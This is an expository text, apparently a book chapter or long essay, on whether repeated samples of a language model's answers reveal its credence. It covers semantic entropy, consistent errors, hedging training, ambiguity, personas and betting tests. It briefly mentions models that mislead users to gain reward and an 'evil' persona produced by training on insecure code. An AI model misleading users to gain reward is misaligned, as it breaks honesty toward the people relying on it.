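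The two methods are compatible on the lake question. The semantic entropy is a reason to be wary, and the vote favors "yes" if we have to choose. But the methods suggest different interpretations of the forty "no" answers. The spread may reflect ignorance, in which case the "no" answers are as much a part of the model's state as the "yes" answers, or the "no" answers may result from mistakes along the way, in which case the model's real answer is "yes".

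We can use either method without deciding between these views. Suppose we weigh a parcel ten times on a kitchen scale. If the readings differ widely, we trust the scale less, and if we need a figure, we take the most common reading. We do this without supposing that the scale has doubts or beliefs about the weight. Semantic entropy requires only that models tend to make more errors where their answers vary more, and voting requires only that the right answer be the most common one on most questions.

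Researchers interpret the same kind of variation in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues call it uncertainty. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers to the same factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. The answers could also express contradictory beliefs. An AUROC of 0.79 supports all three interpretations equally, because each predicts that models will be less reliable on questions where their answers vary.

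Entropy also discards information we need to assign a credence. It is 0.67 whether the model answers "yes" 60% or 40% of the time, so we can't use it to determine which lake the model favours.

### Consistent errors

Both methods fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy is then zero and the vote is unanimous, so both methods treat the answer as reliable. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such cases, such as models that have learned common misconceptions from their training data, mislead users in pursuit of a reward, or make systematic reasoning errors.

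These *consistent errors* are common, as Cicek and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT showed. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked at questions where all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, and report that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Their results for two models and two sets of factual questions, one Chinese and one English, show how much this varies:

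| Model | Chinese SimpleQA: unanimous answers that were wrong | TriviaQA: unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23% | 14% |

The "nearly half" figure therefore comes from the worst of the four combinations, but even in the best one, about one in seven unanimous answers was wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors systematically in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. For these errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples.

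The low scores largely follow from the definition of semantic entropy. When every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so no right answer can have lower entropy. The AUROC is then at most 0.5, which it reaches only if all the right answers are unanimous too. The few values above 0.5 presumably arose because the detector drew its own samples.

The definition also depends on the temperature. Suppose a model answers immediately, and at temperature 1 it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer otherwise. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to almost 99%, and all 15 samples will be wrong about 83% of the time. Some "consistent" errors may therefore come from models that would give the right answer fairly often under other settings.

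Their other findings don't follow from the definition. In the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the frequency of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve, in which case sampling will detect a smaller share of all mistakes.

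Probes of the models' internal activity did better than sampling. Probes that Tan and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on consistent errors. A model's internal states can therefore differ between a right answer and a consistent error even though its answers are unanimous in both cases. But a probe could also score well by learning to recognise the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong, so these results don't necessarily mean that the model doubts its wrong answers.

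### Unanimity without knowledge

A model may repeat a false answer because it firmly believes it. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so every time. If a model is in a similar state, zero entropy accurately measures its doubt, because it has none. Its consistent errors are then a problem for anyone who wants to detect falsehoods, since a model without doubt can still be wrong, but they don't show that entropy mismeasures its confidence.

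Training that rewards correct answers may also have removed the variation. If a model knows only that a painter was Russian, "Moscow" may be its best guess at the birthplace, and it may give that answer in every run even if the guess has only a 20% chance of being right. The answers then agree because the model always gives its best guess, so we can't infer from their agreement whether it is sure of Moscow or in doubt.

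Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes consistent errors, but they mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. One of their results counts against widespread misconceptions as the main cause. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. If most of these errors came from widespread misconceptions, we would expect more overlap, though the larger model may have learned to avoid some of them. The low overlap also makes a second model useful for detecting consistent errors, and adding a probe on one improved detection.

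Ma and colleagues propose detecting ignorance behind unanimous answers from the raw scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. Adding 10 to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't show whether the scores were high or low overall. Ma and colleagues suspect that scores are higher for material the model has trained on extensively. On unanimous answers, where semantic entropy can only score 0.5, their measure scored 0.59 to 0.67. This is a modest improvement, and they acknowledge that the usual training loss doesn't make the size of the scores a measure of confidence. Any connection is a side effect of how developers set up and train the network.

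### Training a model to report its own agreement

Some researchers go further and treat agreement between samples as the model's true confidence. If a chatbot says without hedging that Ladoga is deeper but would say the opposite in 40 runs out of 100, they regard its tone as misleading and train it to hedge in proportion to the disagreement.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions. They defined the model's confidence in an answer as the share of the other samples that didn't contradict it. They then added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "likely" for 55–70% and "somewhat doubtful" for 30–40%. They trained the model on these hedged answers without needing to know which were right.

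If the training works, a hundred runs of the lake example would give about sixty answers of the form "It is likely that Ladoga is deeper" and forty of the form "It is somewhat doubtful that Onega is deeper". Unlike the unhedged answers, these don't contradict each other, and all of them fit a single credence of about 0.6 that Ladoga is deeper.

The training worked fairly well, as measured by a score that is 1 when hedges match agreement perfectly and 0.5 when they are unrelated to it. For the post-trained model OLMo 2 13B, on questions from the dataset PopQA, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Prompting the original model to express its uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The spread of answers changed little, and accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points on three datasets. Oddly, the trained model described about a third of its own PopQA answers as "impossible", because it had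 learned that its other runs would contradict them.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, also start from variation between samples, but don't treat it as a probability. They measure how widely a model's answers spread in meaning, and then use questions with known answers to convert the spread into a chance of error:

P(wrong) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(A × spread + B)))

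They choose A and B so that the resulting probabilities fit the model's actual errors. Finally, they use GRPO to train the model to state this probability after answering, with a higher reward the closer its stated value is to the calculated one.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On trivia questions and questions from Google searches, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 42% to 7%. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, it fell from 32% to 3%. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward based on the Brier score, using only whether each answer was right. Its gap was 16% on the trivia and search questions and 33% on GSM8K, although it was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

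The two approaches would treat consistent errors differently. When Qwen3-8B's answers to a Chinese SimpleQA question all agreed, they were wrong 44% of the time. Eikema and colleagues' method would teach the model to call all these answers "certain". Jenane and colleagues' method, fitted to the same questions, would teach it to estimate the chance of error at near 44%. This would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

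Eikema and colleagues accept that if a model's answer distribution is concentrated on a wrong answer, their method leaves the model confidently wrong. They argue that making the model accurate is a separate task, and that their training only makes its hedges match its own beliefs. Separating the two is reasonable, but it assumes that the answer distribution represents the model's beliefs, which their experiments don't test.

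Their definition of confidence is itself a bridge rule, and it can give incoherent credences. In the earlier example, the model's probabilities are 0.50 for agreeing that Ladoga is deeper, 0.30 for denying it, 0.12 for saying "probably" and 0.08 for declining to answer. Only the denials contradict "yes", so the model's confidence in "yes" is 0.70. Agreement and "probably" both contradict "no", so its confidence in "no" is 0.38. The two add up to 1.08 because a refusal contradicts neither answer, so its 0.08 counts towards both.

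Reward training is a more serious problem because it can turn a 60/40 split between two answers into 92/8. A model trained to hedge according to how often its answers agree would then call the 92% answer "certain". That hedge would match how often the model gives the answer, but the frequency would mostly reflect the reward.

The success of the training also doesn't show that agreement was the model's confidence all along. Developers can train a model to report many facts about itself, and a trained match between its reports and its rate of agreement is not independent evidence about its beliefs. A useful test would be to train another copy to predict how often a *different* model agrees with itself. If that were just as easy, the first model might be judging only how hard the question is for models in general.

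After the training, a user can read in a single run a fairly good forecast of the answers in other runs, whereas before it an observer had to compare many runs to discover the spread. A model could produce such a forecast because it is unsure about lakes, or merely because it has learned how its own answers vary.

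## Splits that express no doubt about a fact

If we ask a model a hundred times to name a prime number, it might say 7 in sixty runs and 13 in the other forty. The counts are the same as in the lake example, but here they give us no reason to suspect doubt. The model could be certain that both numbers are prime and still have to pick one. The answers don't contradict each other either, since both are correct. Similarly, if a user asks a model to flip an imaginary coin and it says "heads" in half the runs, it has done what the user wanted.

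Before we read a split as doubt, we have to check what the question asks for and whose answer the model is giving. A model trained on many writers' text may reproduce the views of several of them, each of whom is certain.

### Questions with several good answers

Semantic entropy is 0.67 for both the primes and the lakes, so it can't be used to distinguish them. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) illustrates the problem with the question "What is a date?" A day in the calendar, a fruit and a romantic meeting are all correct answers, so a model that spreads its answers evenly over them has high semantic entropy and makes no mistakes. Another model with the same entropy might include nonsense among its answers, and a third could repeat one nonsensical answer nearly every time and have almost no entropy.

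Ilia and Aziz therefore count good answers instead of measuring spread. A judge, which can be a person or another language model, decides whether each sampled answer is adequate, and the score is

PROBAR = number of adequate answers ÷ number of answers sampled

The prime numbers score 1, however the model divides its answers between them.

Ilia and Aziz tested the score on answers from OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. For 50 ambiguous questions about short passages, they sorted the answers by hand, by meaning and by adequacy. At every model size, the share of adequate answers (PROBAR) predicted the models' mistakes much better than semantic entropy did. It still did better when a language model judged adequacy and people grouped the meanings. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions without passages, PROBAR did better at every size except 13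 billion. The answers there mostly differed only in wording, so the ambiguity had produced little spread in meaning.

PROBAR, though, measures reliability and is not a bridge rule. To score the lake answers, the judge has to know which lake is deeper. If it does, the score is 0.6, which is how often the model is right, and it would still be 0.6 if every answer came from a momentary slip. Ilia and Aziz suggest that PROBAR does well on unambiguous questions because it detects confident wrong answers. It can do so only with the judge's knowledge.

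*Why Don't You Know?* separates the effects of open questions from those of vague ones. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three matched questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another is open and accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). The third replaces names with vague expressions, so nobody could answer it without asking for more information. The researchers applied 16 measures of uncertainty to five models' answers.

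Open questions raised the uncertainty scores. If a question has N equally good answers and a model spreads its probability evenly over them, each answer gets 1/N. A measure based on the logarithm of that probability then gives ln N, which grows with N even if the model knows every answer. Samples also agree less often, so measures based on agreement give high uncertainty even when the model knows the answers.

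Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They answered one reading of the question with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A model that gives the same answer in every run may therefore have failed to detect that the question had no definite answer.

Either effect alone made the scores worse at predicting errors. The researchers rated each measure by how well it picked out answers to discard, from 0 for no better than discarding at random to 1 for perfect. On average, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions, 0.43 on the open ones, and 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions. The rating for the confidence that models stated in words fell most on open questions, from 0.61 to 0.26. A smaller test with the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the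 same kind of decline.

### Ambiguous questions

Some ambiguous questions produce splits. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question about the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. Granite is the most common in the continental crust, while mafic rocks (dark rocks such as basalt) dominate under the oceans. A model that knew both facts might still answer "granite" in sixty runs and "mafic rocks" in forty.

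We can test this explanation by removing the ambiguity. If the model always answers "granite" when we ask about the continents and "mafic rocks" when we ask about the ocean floor, the original split came from the wording. If its answers still split on the clarified questions, it is unsure about rocks. The lake question is also slightly ambiguous, because "deeper" could refer to maximum or average depth, but Ladoga is deeper than Onega in both senses, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the forty "no" answers.

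Clarification works less well for another of their examples, "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Their dataset accepts both answers, because the collapse of Roman institutions supports "yes" and the intellectual achievements of the Islamic and Carolingian worlds support "no". Here the evidence conflicts, and so do the meanings of the words. A historian might reasonably be undecided, so a split could express something close to doubt even though both answers count as correct.

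The shape of the answer distribution is weak evidence of which kind of question produced it. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to identify AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from Llama 3.1 8B's answers, semantic entropy achieved an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used the model's internal activity reached 0.73. They also found that errors became much more frequent as semantic entropy rose on clear questions, but were about equally frequent at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones. They cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that measures based on agreement among answers are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when the question is unambiguous.

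Some of the evidence that semantic entropy detects errors comes from TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are ambiguous, although they were meant to have clear answers. Taking ambiguity into account improved error prediction on TriviaQA too.

### Ignorance and chance

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric* if it comes from chance or real variety. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of predicting a fair coin flip, where more training could not improve on a probability of 50%. If the coin has already landed under someone's hand, the same 50% reflects a lack of knowledge, because looking at the coin would show which side is up.

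The distinction doesn't fit every case neatly. *Why Don't You Know?* points out that variety among good answers isn't noise, and that ambiguity isn't irreducible, because a user can remove it by explaining what they meant.

Whether a split expresses doubt about a fact also depends on what the model is predicting. Which lake is deeper is a fixed fact that a reference book would settle. But a base model predicts text, and if 60% of the people who write about the lakes say that Ladoga is deeper, even a network with complete information about these writers' habits would give 60/40. Its uncertainty about the text would be aleatoric.

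Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for a way to tell whether a model spreads its probability over several continuations of ordinary text because it lacks knowledge or because the text could naturally continue in many ways. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability there lacks knowledge. Even a perfect model would spread its probability after "Vänern is", because many continuations are natural.

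The idea is that a model should react differently to a hint in the two cases. Someone who doesn't know which country Vänern is in should accept an answer they have just read, but someone choosing among many good ways to continue a sentence has no reason to copy another writer's choice.

The researchers first checked that a network could learn this in an artificial setting. Each question was a string of bits, and its answer was a single bit. The first bit of the question showed its type, and the next ones identified the individual question. For one type, the researchers drew each answer at random once and then kept it fixed, so the network could in principle memorize it. For the other type, they drew a new random answer every time the question appeared. They trained a small language model, with about 100 million parameters, on prompts that sometimes contained an earlier copy of the question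 with its answer.

Without a hint, the trained model gave the two answers roughly equal probability for both types of question. The researchers then put a copy of the question with an answer in front of the prompt. The model adopted the answer it had been shown, whether or not it was correct, when the answer was a fixed fact, but its probabilities didn't change when the answer was random.

Log loss explains this behaviour. If the answer is fixed, copying it makes the model right every time, but if the answer is random, the loss is lowest when the model gives each option a 50% probability. Without a hint, the two types of question produce the same answer distribution, so counting answers can't separate them. But the model contains information about the difference and uses it when given a hint.

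### A hint test on real text

Ahdritz and colleagues then tried a similar test, the *in-context learning test*, on models trained on ordinary text:

1. Take a passage that stops just before a token about which the model is unsure.
2. Add one of the model's own likeliest continuations, and place this completed passage before the original one, as if it came from a separate document.
3. Run the model on the combined text and measure the entropy of its next prediction.
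4. Repeat this for its other likely continuations and keep the lowest entropy.

If at least one hint brings the entropy close to zero, that suggests the model's uncertainty came from missing knowledge. If the entropy stays high after every hint, the uncertainty probably reflects a real variety of valid answers.

Real text doesn't come with labels for the two kinds of uncertainty, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model was unsure, they attributed its uncertainty to a lack of knowledge if the large model was nearly certain, and counted it as aleatoric if the large model was also unsure. They tested LLaMA models on recent Wikipedia articles that weren't in the training data, and compared only tokens on which the small model was about equally unsure.

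For the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the test had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. The model's original entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56, so the reaction to hints carried information that the spread alone did not. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the test scored only 0.61. On Pythia, another family of base models, it scored 0.53 to 0.54, no better than the original entropy.

The test depends on the marker that separates the hint from the passage. In one comparison, it scored 0.68 with a marker for the start of a new document and 0.56 with no separator. Ahdritz and colleagues explain that a fact should recur across documents, while a free choice need not. We would add that a writer who has made a free choice tends to stick to it within a document, so without a separator the model may repeat the hint whether it concerns a fact or a free choice.

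Probes of the small model's internal activity did considerably better than hints. On Wikipedia, their AUROC for predicting whether the larger LLaMA model would be certain was 0.93 or 0.94. Without further training, their AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and question-and-answer forums. These figures come from an easier version of the task that leaves out borderline tokens. Including those tokens lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75% in one typical case.

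The labels limit what either method can show. The larger model may also lack a knowable fact, which then ends up in the aleatoric group. It may also have memorized a passage that nobody could have predicted, which makes real variety look like a gap in the small model's knowledge. The researchers tried to get more reliable labels by writing pairs such as "Stockholm is located in" (one answer) and "Sweden is home to" (many), but they couldn't get enough varied questions or make the models behave as expected.

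Related work gives reasons for caution about using context to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) gave models worked examples in the prompt and corrupted a growing share of the answers. Measured aleatoric uncertainty rose in proportion to the corruption, but measured epistemic uncertainty also rose. The experiment differed from the hint test, but it shows that the contents of a prompt can change both quantities at once. A method by Yadkori and colleagues, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues include in their comparison, measures how strongly earlier answers in the prompt influence later ones. Like the hint test, it assumes that context does not affect aleatoric uncertainty.

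We could apply the hint test to the lakes by placing a separate document before the question. The document would say that Ladoga is deeper in one version and that Onega is deeper in the other. If the model's answers follow the document in both versions, its original split expresses uncertainty about a fixed fact. If they stay near 60/40 in both, the model may have learned that writers disagree in a stable proportion, so one more writer's opinion doesn't change the split.

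Neither result would be conclusive. A person who had already read dozens of conflicting reports about the lakes might ignore one more while still being uncertain. A chatbot might follow the document only because its training rewarded using information in the prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues reported their hint-test results for base models, so the test may not work for chatbots.

### Several speakers, each of them certain

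Imagine that a base model's training text contains many writers who mention the two lakes. Sixty percent of them are certain that Ladoga is deeper, and the rest are certain that it isn't. If the model continues a text as one of these writers would, then

P(yes) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

A single speaker with a credence of 0.6 would produce the same split by matching how often it says "yes" to its confidence. But no speaker in the mixture has any doubt or holds contradictory beliefs. More samples won't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same proportion of "yes" answers in any number of separate conversations.

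*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model roughly as a simulator that can play any number of characters. The model keeps a range of characters in play, all consistent with the text so far, and narrows the range as the text grows, rather than picking one at the start like an actor who has studied a part.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes/no questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without first choosing an object, and each answer rules out some of the objects that were still possible. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that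 fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the beginning.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of Twenty Questions, in which people start with no object and one emerges from the questions. The paper presents a web application that lets students see the same thing happen with a language model.

A chatbot can commit to an object by writing it down. Shanahan and colleagues mention that it could do this in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Many current models can do it in the chain of thought they write before answering. As long as that text stays in the input, every regenerated reply should name the same object.

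The same holds for the lake question. If the model answers immediately, its runs are identical until it samples the first token, so we can't say that a believer in Ladoga was speaking in sixty of them and a doubter in forty. The two speakers are a way of describing the 60/40 split, and a run sounds like one of them only after the model has sampled "yes" or "no". If the model reasons first, its runs can start to sound like different speakers well before the answer, as soon as their chains of thought diverge.

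### Why asking twice doesn't settle it

It seems we could distinguish one uncertain speaker from a mixture of certain ones by asking each speaker twice. If an uncertain speaker answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and the two answers are independent, both are "yes" 36% of the time and both are "no" 16% of the time. The uncertain speaker's answers therefore agree 52% of the time, while a certain speaker's answers always agree.

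It is hard to get two answers from the same speaker. In separate conversations, the model starts again from the prompt, so the second answer may come from a different speaker. Within a single conversation, the first answer is part of the input for the second, and a model that had been undecided will tend to repeat itself to be consistent.

| How we get the two answers | Agreement if one speaker has a credence of 0.6 | Agreement if every speaker is certain |
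|---|---|---|
| In separate conversations | 52% | 52% |
| From the same speaker, with the first answer hidden | 52% | 100% |
| In one conversation, with the first answer visible | Close to 100% | 100% |

Only the setup with the hidden answer would distinguish between the explanations, and we can't use it with a model that answers immediately. Deleting the first answer from the conversation also removes all that distinguished this speaker from the others, so the model returns to a 60/40 split.

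The model needn't intend to be consistent for its answers to agree. Predicting text well is enough. Suppose the speakers are less extreme, so that 62.5% of them say "yes" with probability 0.9 and 37.5% say it with probability 0.1. The overall probability of "yes" is again 0.6. After one "yes", the probability that the text comes from a speaker who favours "yes" is

0.625 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.94

and the probability of another "yes" rises to 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1, or about 0.85. The first answer is evidence about who is speaking, and a good forecaster of text uses it.

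An experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggests how a model keeps up a character once it has started. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to compute later ones. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to speak as if it were conscious. They kept the words the same but slightly altered the stored results for the model's earlier replies, moving them towards those of an ordinary assistant. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results, and a language model every time with the altered ones. So a later answer in a conversation depends on the stored results from earlier answers as well as on their wording, though Beckmann and Butlin call the finding preliminary.

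The network computes these traces from the text, and a server that takes over a conversation can rebuild them almost exactly from the transcript. So they don't provide a hidden speaker that exists before the first answer.

A more promising approach is to look at what else changes with the answer, as in the test for compartments that uses copied runs. A speaker who thinks Onega is deeper should have other opinions that fit that belief, while an uncertain speaker need not.

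### Does a chatbot still have many speakers?

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Developers train a chatbot to behave as one character, a helpful assistant, so a mixture of speakers is a less natural explanation of its splits. Beckmann and Butlin describe the *persona selection model*, a proposal by Marks and colleagues that a base model learns to infer what sort of person wrote a text because this helps it predict the next word, and that later training shifts most of the weight to the assistant without removing the other characters.

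Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word *persona* for a stable character that a model returns to and that has broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They think the evidence is strongest for the assistant persona, but also good for an "evil" persona, which can appear when developers train a model on a narrow bad behavior such as writing insecure code. If there are only a few personas, and an ordinary question about lakes nearly always brings out the assistant, then 60 "yes" and 40 "no" answers would mostly come from the assistant. The split would then need an explanation other than a change of persona, such as doubt on the assistant's part or slips in its answers.

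Many characters that a model plays aren't personas in this sense. It can imitate Charles Darwin, but Beckmann and Butlin doubt that it has a distinct Darwin persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines whether a model takes on a role's beliefs or merely plays the role, by comparing claims that people of a historical period believed with claims they would have rejected. In Beckmann and Butlin's account of this research, playing historical roles convincingly left the model's internal representation of what is true largely unchanged, while the training that produces the evil persona changed it more broadly.

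If the "no" answers come from a shallow role, the model may represent Ladoga as the deeper lake throughout, even when it writes the opposite. If they come from a deep persona, what the model represents as true may change with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite support for this from Lampinen and colleagues, who found that an internal signal marking claims as true or false depended on which persona was active. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that a change of persona literally replaces one mind with another, in which case contradictory answers from two personas would be a disagreement between two believers.

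### Splits that portray a population

Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer surveys or play economic games as many different people would, hoping to learn about people more cheaply. If 60% of the public supports a policy, a model that simulates members of the public should express support in about 60% of runs. This split correctly represents disagreement among the public, and a model could produce it while being quite certain of the 60% figure.

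In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models do this, using records of 6,279 people who had played economic games online and 1,886 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire. In one task, the prompt contained the rules of a game but nothing about any particular player, and they compared the spread of the model's moves with the spread of people's first moves. In other tasks, the prompt also included something about the person, such as their age or their answers to other questions.

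The general-purpose models' predictions varied less than the human responses did. Huang and colleagues measured this as the ratio of each model's standard deviation to the human one, averaged over nine tasks. Among the leading models, the ratio was 0.53 for Claude Opus 5, 0.63 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.93 for Centaur-70B, which other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments.

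On a yes/no question that divides people 60/40, a model with a ratio of 0.53 would split its answers about 93/7, one with a ratio of 0.70 about 86/14, and Centaur about 71/29. Someone who read the 93/7 split as a degree of belief would conclude that the model was nearly certain, when it had only overstated how much people agree.

A model can also learn the proportions in which people disagree without learning much about who holds which view. Centaur ranked second of the 20 models at matching the distribution of human responses, but eighteenth at predicting what a particular person would do. Claude Opus 5 ranked third at matching distributions and first at predicting individuals. When Huang and colleagues trained two open models on a wide range of behavioural data, the match to human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while predictions about individuals improved by only 4% to 12%.

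With a survey prompt, the model is supposed to speak for other people. The lake question contains no such instruction, and a chatbot presumably answers it as the assistant. But a base model may portray a population without being told to.

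## Whether the split predicts what else the model says and does

If a model's 60/40 split on the lake question expresses a credence, that credence should also show in the model's other answers and choices. A person with a credence of 0.6 that Ladoga is deeper will put the chance at about 60% when asked. They will also accept a bet that wins two points if Ladoga is deeper and loses one if it isn't, because that bet gains points on average whenever the chance is above one in three. They will turn down a bet that wins one point and loses two, because it gains points on average only when the chance is above two in three. A model that only reproduces how writers divide over the lakes might not bet this way.

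We can call this a functional test of credence. It tests whether one number, inferred from some of a model's responses, predicts the rest. A single question can't settle this, because we could explain away any mismatch by supposing that the model tends to avoid bets or rounds its probabilities up. Over hundreds of questions, a tendency to avoid bets must affect the model's responses in the same way every time, and its responses must otherwise follow the credence.

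### One number behind sixteen responses

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder apply such a test to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose three domains in which the model has to judge a yes/no fact from incomplete evidence:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age and weight
- whether a certain player is a werewolf, given the transcript of a game in which players try to unmask hidden werewolves
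- whether the average outcome of a social-science experiment was higher in one condition than in the other

Each domain had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 different prompts about every case, once each, at temperature 1. Three prompts asked for an assessment: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve presented four decision thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, the model had to

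- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%,
- treat a missed case as four times as costly as an unnecessary screening, or
- accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise.

For someone who only wants the best average payoff, these are the same decision.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that accounts for everything the sixteen responses have in common. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. A stated probability scatters around z, and decisions follow the formula

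logit Pr(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

Here logit means the logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and "yes" means screening the patient, voting against the player or accepting the bet. Each prompt has its own a and b. The slope b has to be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated a and b on some of the cases. On other cases, they inferred z from the three assessments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the assessments.

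For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), while guessing would be right half the time. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the responses. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

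A formula with enough parameters can fit almost any data, so predicting data it wasn't fitted to is a stronger test. Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted the third, or estimated it in two domains and predicted the other. The predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variance for the strongest models, but became significantly less accurate for weaker ones.

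For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other responses together. It was a poorer summary for weak models.

Weaker models also showed *framing effects*, meaning they treated equivalent decisions differently. For instance, they often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. (This need not be irrational, because someone who dislikes risk would do the same.) The effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, since their decisions varied systematically with z, but may not hold them as probabilities.

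### From a credence to a split

In the formula, the credence z and the probability of saying "yes" are separate quantities. Suppose the formula also describes answers to the lake question and a is 0, so the model favours "yes" exactly when z is above 0.5. With b = 1, the two quantities are equal, so a credence of 0.6 produces 60% "yes". With b = 10, the odds of "yes" at the same credence are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which gives 98% "yes". A 60/40 split at b = 10 therefore implies a credence of only 0.51.

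| Slope b | Share of "yes" if the credence is 0.6 | Credence if the split is 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.51 |

These values of b are only illustrations, but Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to acting on a threshold, almost always choosing one action below a certain z and the other above it, which corresponds to a large b. In weaker models, the probability of "yes" rose slowly and noisily with z. A slope of b = 10 sharpens the answers as much as a temperature of 0.1 would, even when the model runs at temperature 1. A split is therefore likely to overstate how far a strong model leans towards its more frequent answer.

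The threshold need not be 0.5 either. If a cautious model tends to say "yes" only when its credence is above 0.7, then with b = 10 a 60/40 split implies a credence of about 0.71. When the slope is steep, a split mainly shows that the credence is near the threshold, and the exact proportions add little.

If a strong model splits 60/40 on the lakes because its credence is close to 0.5, it should also state a probability near 50%, accept a bet that wins two points or loses one, and decline a bet that wins one point or loses two. If it instead says in every run that it is 90% sure of Ladoga, and bets accordingly, that 90% doesn't explain its forty "no" answers, and we would have to look for another cause, such as slips in generation.

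Smolin and Wilder didn't test this, because they took only one response to each prompt about each case. When their curves give a 60% chance of "yes" at some value of z, that is the share of "yes" among different cases with similar z. The model might split 60/40 on each of those cases, or it might always say "yes" to 60% of them and always "no" to the rest. Only repeated runs of the same prompt would distinguish the two, so applying the formula to a hundred runs of the lake question assumes that repeated runs of one case split the same way as single runs of similar cases.

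### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

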